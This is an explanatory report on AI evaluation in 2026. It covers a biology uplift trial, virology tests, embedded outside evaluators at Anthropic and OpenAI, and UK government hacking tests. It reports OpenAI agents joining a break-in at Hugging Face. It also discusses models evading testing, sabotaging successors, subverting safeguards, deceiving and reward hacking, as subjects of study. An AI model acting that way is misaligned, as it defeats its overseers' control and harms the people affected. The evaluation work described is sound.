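None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at it, against 63% of the group without AI, and that difference was significant. But this comparison leaves out people who dropped out, which weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

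The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were in, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with some confidence that the effect was not large. That is fair, but a security agency might still worry about an effect near the top of the interval.

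*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### Why a written test could not replace it

Written tests had suggested a larger effect. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions cover practical problems in virology, often with images, and a model must pick out every correct statement from a list. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

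SecureBio has also helped develop longer tasks in which an AI agent plans a complex virology procedure. Another of its tests examines whether a model can design DNA orders that get past suppliers' checks. Anthropic uses all three on its own models. In mid-2026 its Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on the virology test, on which experts average 22%.

A low score on such a test used to be good evidence that a model was safe in this respect. Models now beat the experts, so the scores are no longer reassuring, but a high score doesn't show that a novice could use the answers. Before the results of the trial were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, and both figures were far too high.

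Hong and colleagues suggest reasons for the gap. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice must work out what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. The AI group's opinion of the models fell during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

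### What the trial needed

While a software test needs questions, computers and engineers, Active Site's trial needed a laboratory equipped for moderate-risk biological work, approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, and safety officers to watch over the participants. Active Site also had to recruit people who could attend five days a week for eight weeks, and pay them by the hour. An advisory board with experts in virology, biosecurity and national security considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous.

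Luca Righetti, a co-author who works at METR, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million in a post for METR (2026). Four people worked on it for more than a year. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, $2.9 million. Righetti concludes that a shortage of talent, especially people who can run a complicated operation, is a bigger obstacle than money. The comparison slightly favors the trial, since testers can rerun a set of questions on each new model for very little money. Righetti responds that most such tests now become too easy for models within months.

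Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on the advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it. Staff from several developers also helped with the design and operations. The trial was therefore less independent of the industry than METR's work, for which it refuses company money. Registering the analysis in advance and not telling assessors which group each participant was in made it hard for anyone to bias the result, but these precautions do not prevent industry influence on the choice of question.

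### How many people a trial needs

Active Site planned for about 75 people in each group because its pilot work suggested success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without AI and that a new trial should be able to detect a rise to 10%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the 5% significance level). The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

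n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

*p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates, 0.05 and 0.10, and *p* is their average, 0.075. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. The two terms in the square brackets are 0.730 and 0.312. The square of their sum is about 1.086, and dividing that by 0.05² gives 434.4, so each group needs 435 people.

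With 77 people in each group, we would expect about four successes in one and eight in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. With 435 people in each, we would expect about 22 and 44.

The next table applies the formula to larger effects. The costs assume Active Site's average of about $12,400 per participant, and the last column assumes a laboratory that can take 153 people every eight weeks.

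| Success without AI and with it | People per group | Total | Cost | Eight-week rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 49 | 98 | $1.2 million | 1 |
| 5% and 20% | 76 | 152 | $1.9 million | 1 |
| 5% and 15% | 141 | 282 | $3.5 million | 2 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 870 | $10.8 million | 6 |

The real cost of a larger trial would probably be lower, because nobody would have to pay for the design and much of the equipment again. If half of Active Site's $1.9 million went on such fixed costs, a trial with 870 people would cost about $6.4 million. It would still take nearly a year in one laboratory, or need six laboratories working at once. Researchers who wanted to measure several models separately would need 435 more people for each additional model.

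A trial of the original size is large enough to detect very large effects. About 100 participants would be enough to detect a fivefold effect, which forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak if a future trial found it. Researchers can also learn more from a small trial by counting how many people complete intermediate steps, since more people succeed at those, though completing them is weaker evidence that anyone could finish the whole procedure.

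### The models had moved on

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it, so they did most of the work with older models. Active Site published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 stated that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The trial cannot confirm or refute that judgement, because it tested models more than a year older.

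*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the conversations and notebooks of the trial's AI group. In the original analysis of the DNA task, 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested a lack of practical skill. The notebooks showed that many had also ordered the wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

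This suggests that both bad advice from the models and poor manual skill held people back. The 29 may also have been the more able participants, so the others might not have matched them even with better advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect, but nobody can work out its size from the old conversations.

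Righetti proposes running such trials every six months, alongside quicker tests for each new model. If a trial found a danger, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. As Righetti acknowledges, this works only if the developer can still change or withdraw the model, and if a few months of extra risk are tolerable. Regular trials also require a permanent team and laboratory, which is one argument for public facilities such as the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab.

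### Other uplift studies and cheaper substitutes

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as Active Site's study, found a much larger effect. Its 57 novices worked on biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, the novices with AI also beat experts who had no AI.

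The tasks are a more likely explanation for the difference than the models, which were of the same generation in both studies. In a computer test, a novice can submit a model's correct answer directly, but in a laboratory they must still carry it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, similarly suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The computer study also had weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

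Developers often use a cheaper exercise, in which people write a plan for a laboratory procedure and experts mark it. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write such a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Markers checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6. A third group, of just six people, had only the internet and did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Anthropic warns that even a perfect plan would still leave a large gap between the plan and a successful experiment.

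Its later exercises also used small groups. In one, on protecting a crop from an imaginary disease, two of the three teams led by general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. The result is striking, but it comes from six teams working on one problem, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding in November that no plan in its latest series had scored above three out of ten for feasibility, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of the first model to overcome the remaining problems.

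Another way to save effort is to compare a new model with an older one. METR did this outside biology in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a program needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. This design can't show how either group would have done without AI.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes a test without human participants. In its 100 tasks, AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. The test is closer to laboratory work than a quiz is, and OpenAI can repeat it for every model, but it does not measure whether a novice could produce the data or act on the interpretation.

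Before releasing its model Beam, the developer Reflection compared it with a rival model, Kimi K3. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices planned a procedure with Beam and another ten with Kimi K3, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If experts had graded each plan pass or fail, a comparison this small could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a rise in the pass rate from 10% to about 70%. Reflection acknowledges in the report that the exercise could not measure laboratory skill or show whether the plans would work. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

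## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Reflection tested Beam before releasing it, and developers have usually invited outsiders to test their models before release too. Since launching GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups examine early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and carrying out long unsupervised tasks. The testers used their own methods, but GPT-5 was close to release, and developers often use a model internally long before then. METR avoided this problem in its Frontier Risk Report by assessing whole companies instead of single models, on a schedule that did not depend on releases. Few others were making similar assessments when one of OpenAI's tests went wrong in the summer of 2026.

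### The Hugging Face incident and METR's inquiry

Several of OpenAI's autonomous agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that by early August OpenAI had published details of how the agents coordinated. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that these details shook the AI field and drew public attention to the risk of a catastrophe.

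METR investigated the incident and published its report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account. An inquiry like this differs from ordinary testing because investigators have to reconstruct what happened from the company's records. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that METR tried to publish as much of its evidence as possible. The report includes an appendix on methods but not METR's prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can.

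OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. In September OpenAI identified six more incidents. It also proposed a voluntary scheme for reporting such incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases.

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo gave three reasons why such testing comes too late. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, when a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or sabotage its successor. Second, much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors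 cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning, and no one can test those by sending the model questions. Third, models may show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they are being tested.

Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its reasons are still good, but the incident is stronger evidence against late testing than for embedding. OpenAI's own employees were slow to link the intrusion to their tests, and outsiders with the same access might have missed it too. A better argument for embedding outsiders is that they would have had less reason to keep quiet about what they found.

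### Pledges and minimum conditions

By then the heads of several companies had accepted the idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 12 September Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also spoke in favour of embedding evaluators.

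Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, that pledge is looser than Altman's, because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor to read its documents, which would not be enough to keep Altman's. The White House preferred to let the industry police itself. One official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies needed to agree among themselves on what they wanted.

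On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The company does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and pays them nothing that depends on their findings.
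2. Each company takes in several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only through a time-limited process and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
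4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on their funding even if they reach such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to customers' sensitive data. This includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Many others work for evaluation organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and Active Site, so evaluators helped set the terms for their own work. The conditions are still useful for judging companies because they are specific enough that a company can fail to meet them.

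The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard that defines operating terms for evaluations. METR used it in the Frontier Risk Report, Transluce in a mental health evaluation, and SecureBio in its published principles. AEF-1 was therefore in use before the embedding programmes began, but no law requires a company to accept it.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff received company hardware, a workspace and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, which comes close to meeting the fifth condition.

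METR takes no payment for the work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says these cover certain sensitive findings, while METR says Anthropic can require it to redact any non-public information in its report.

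The first result was METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had begun the work before Amodei's pledge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, about 15 interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. The staff time comes to about 28 weeks of one person's work. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

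METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been growing 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

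Anthropic's redactions make that guess hard for a reader to judge. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might have disagreed with METR.

The restriction soon led to a dispute with the British parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. Anthropic refused to hand over the unredacted report. White (2026) wrote for the company on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White acknowledged that withholding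 it "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter also headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The letter argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne has a point, since Anthropic's stated concern is about competitors. The committee could leak the report, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read it in a secure room.

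METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, with more access than it had for the February report. In the earlier review, METR worked from the report and some non-public material, and found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared.

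For the August report, METR had a private version and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and Anthropic let it publish that unflattering finding. In August METR could form its own view of how capable the models were, whereas in February it had mostly been limited to criticising Anthropic's argument.

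### SecureBio and Accenture

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights than METR. SecureBio has expertise in biology, which METR lacks. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

Accenture's role involves the most money. Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September, the day of the open letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead a team that tests models and their safeguards, tries to make the models misbehave, and assesses their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for this work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, enough to pay for about a hundred laboratory trials like Active Site's.

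A large consultancy like Accenture can hire and train people on a scale that METR can't. But Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and Accenture's main business includes helping companies and governments deploy AI. The letter's first condition allows payment that doesn't depend on the findings, but rules out other significant business between the two companies. A consultancy that deploys AI for its clients may find it hard to avoid such business with a leading supplier of models.

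### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 22 September, before naming any assessors, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This rule is common in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. It suits a software flaw better than a finding that a company's monitoring is poor, because the public might want to know about poor monitoring before it is fixed.

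On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on secure work at its offices, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each assessor works within its own agreed scope.

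Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of the pilots with a stated size. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, records from its monitors, and conversations with researchers.

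Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for something to be removed because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an employee tells its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard to get confirmation.

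METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can choose its own priorities and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run. The second, which the two sides have agreed only provisionally, is a test of OpenAI's monitors.

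Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which staff of this non-profit research laboratory will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task). They will see selected tests, many transcripts, documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe, and the raw chains of thought of a handful of models, at least one of them available only inside OpenAI. OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks but no payment, and must approve each member of the team.

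Transluce controls its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more serious because the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on what happens before release, and the public will get no results from this pilot about that period. To partly offset this, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. Transluce will also publish a record of what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

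Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different role. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to assess a company that might buy it.

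### Comparing the terms

The table sets METR's arrangement at Anthropic beside the OpenAI programme as a whole.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, data and records, agreed separately with each assessor |
| Scope | Risk assessments, beginning with AI's effect on research | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
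| Payment | None; free tokens | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information |
| Delay | METR published its first assessment a week after finishing work | OpenAI may request a delay |
| Right to publish | No veto by Anthropic | Assessors publish independently, but Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |

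Neither programme meets all five of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. The scores below are judgements based on the published terms and how the companies have applied them so far.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independence | Largely met | Largely met for METR and Transluce; doubtful for Goodfire |
| 2. Several organisations and kinds of expertise | Partly met | Partly met |
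| 3. Transparency | Partly met | Partly met |
| 4. Protection from retaliation | Partly met | Partly met |
| 5. Access equal to senior staff | Largely met | Not met |

The second condition applies to each company's whole programme. Anthropic's covers more kinds of risk because it includes SecureBio for biology, but only METR has employee-like access. OpenAI has more outside organisations working inside the company, but the first assessments all concern alignment and safeguards, and none covers biological weapons.

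The signatories wanted the public to see findings and evidence, but they allow a company to protect critical interests in intellectual property. Anthropic could argue that this exception covers its redactions, which removed most of the best evidence from METR's first assessment. OpenAI has done better in one respect by giving Transluce a direct route to a board committee. OpenAI's assessors have not yet reported, so nobody knows how heavily the company will redact their findings.

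The partial marks on retaliation reflect the evaluators' circumstances more than the companies' promises. METR takes no fees, so it has none to lose by publishing something unwelcome, but it and the other evaluators could still lose their access.

### The gap between Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

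Von Arx considers interviews important because employees point out what an evaluator has missed. An outsider who can see only the records named in an agreement is unlikely to discover that the important ones are elsewhere.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors may have deep access to the particular models they study, but that is not what Altman promised.

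Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI undertook voluntarily, and approves of its choice of partners. But OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is backing away from it. The pilots could still lead to something better. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, though they have not settled the details. If that assessment also excludes internal-only models, the more pessimistic reading will look right.

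### Access and evidence

Better access would not answer every objection. A 2026 article from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is titled *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

In the fullest version of the argument, Cotra says that embedded evaluators should behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and publishing the evidence for and against them. Much of the discussion assumes that evaluators will verify companies' safety claims, but Cotra argues that those claims are too vague to verify and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Publishing this evidence could let other companies copy safety methods that work and let scientists outside the industry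 join the debate. It could also help readers tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to its host.

Cotra wrote this in September, and METR's assessment at Anthropic soon became a difficult case for it. METR had much better access than an ordinary outside tester, yet readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust than in the Hugging Face inquiry. Cotra allows for redactions, and Anthropic's commercial reason for them has some merit. But if companies use that reason to redact most of the evidence, the public will have no way to check the evaluators' conclusions.

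### Personal ties

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out individuals at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work for METR.

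A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to the work.

The timing rebuts a charge that Christiano sat on the board during the inquiry, but it doesn't resolve the more general worry about an evaluator's friends and family. Disclosing such ties is more practical than excluding everyone who has them. Adding a second team without such ties is also more practical, and is one reason for the letter's condition that there be several organisations. Defence contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients and could provide evaluators from outside this circle. Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's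 models, which some consider unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees feel able to tell them. On 9 October, five weeks before it announced the four assessors, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

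The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the style of communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

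Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company that holds dangerous information needs rules about who may pass it on, even to a trusted evaluator. But an OpenAI employee who isn't sure what the rules allow now has a strong reason to say less. The open letter doesn't address this problem. Its fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, but the employees who talk to them have only their employer's policies and whatever protection the law gives whistleblowers.

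### Amodei's proposal for a law

All these arrangements are voluntary. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but depended only on their goodwill. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. White describes this part of the plan as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Amodei opposes a general pause.

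David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. The charge deserves some weight, because Anthropic already has evaluators in place and a legal duty would cost it less than it would cost a smaller rival. But the duty would also prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement if the findings became inconvenient.

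A law could also set some of the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI now negotiate for themselves. For example, it could give a regulator or a parliamentary committee the right to read an unredacted report, and protect employees who speak to evaluators. But a law could not supply the people to do the evaluations. If the five companies whose heads backed embedding evaluators in September each took in a team of six, they would need 30 people. METR has 25 technical staff in total, so other organisations or governments would have to supply most of the 30.

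## The UK AI Security Institute: a government builds its own testing staff

The British government's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, at least four times as many as METR. The institute's staff include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The government funds it, so it doesn't need donors or fees from the companies whose models it tests. But it has no more legal right to see those models than METR does.

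### Building the staff

The institute grew out of a meeting in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound consequences for government, jobs and national security. That spring the government had also set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models. The taskforce became the institute, which Sunak announced in November at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

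By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco to hire there and work closely with its American counterpart. That month it announced the free release of Inspect, its testing software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute began giving away more of the software behind its evaluations, which saves smaller assessors from writing their own.

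Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. The institute tells candidates that it can "operate like a startup" inside government, and offers them substantial computing resources and priority access to the best models. For a researcher who wants to study models before release, that access is a reason to accept a lower salary. If developers stopped providing early access, the institute could lose staff as well as test results.

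Demands on the staff are growing. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

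Official figures give only a rough idea of how much testing the institute does. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, said it had tested over 30 models since November 2023. Narayan (2026) gave the same figure six months later, so it is better read as a minimum than as a count. In January 2026 another parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested. Developers may share models more readily if the government keeps this confidential, but nobody outside government can tell which of them are not giving early access.

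Members of Parliament have also had trouble getting answers. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had been waiting almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested.

### What the hacking tests involve

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* describes two of the tests that the institute ran on Anthropic's model. In capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. A longer test, called The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. The model took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

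The average also reflects how far the unfinished attempts got, which the count of complete attacks does not. The three complete attacks account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the seven unfinished attempts got through about 18 steps each, a little over half the attack. A model that completed three attacks but failed at the second step in the other seven attempts would have the same count and be much less dangerous. The model also did better with more computing resources, so an attacker with a larger budget might have got further than the institute did.

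Such a network takes skilled security engineers to build, and models soon become too capable for it. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 the institute had found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

The institute also needs developers' help to measure the most a model can do. In the hacking tests that led to its accidents in 2026, it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* notes that this limits what the results show about normal use, since customers get the model with its filters on. The results do show what could happen if someone got round the filters or stole the model. Customers normally can't turn the filters off, so an assessor who wants such results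 has to ask the developer, even when the model is already on sale.

### How far open models lag behind

The AI Security Institute has used this testing to compare open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, whereas a closed model stays on computers its developer controls. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

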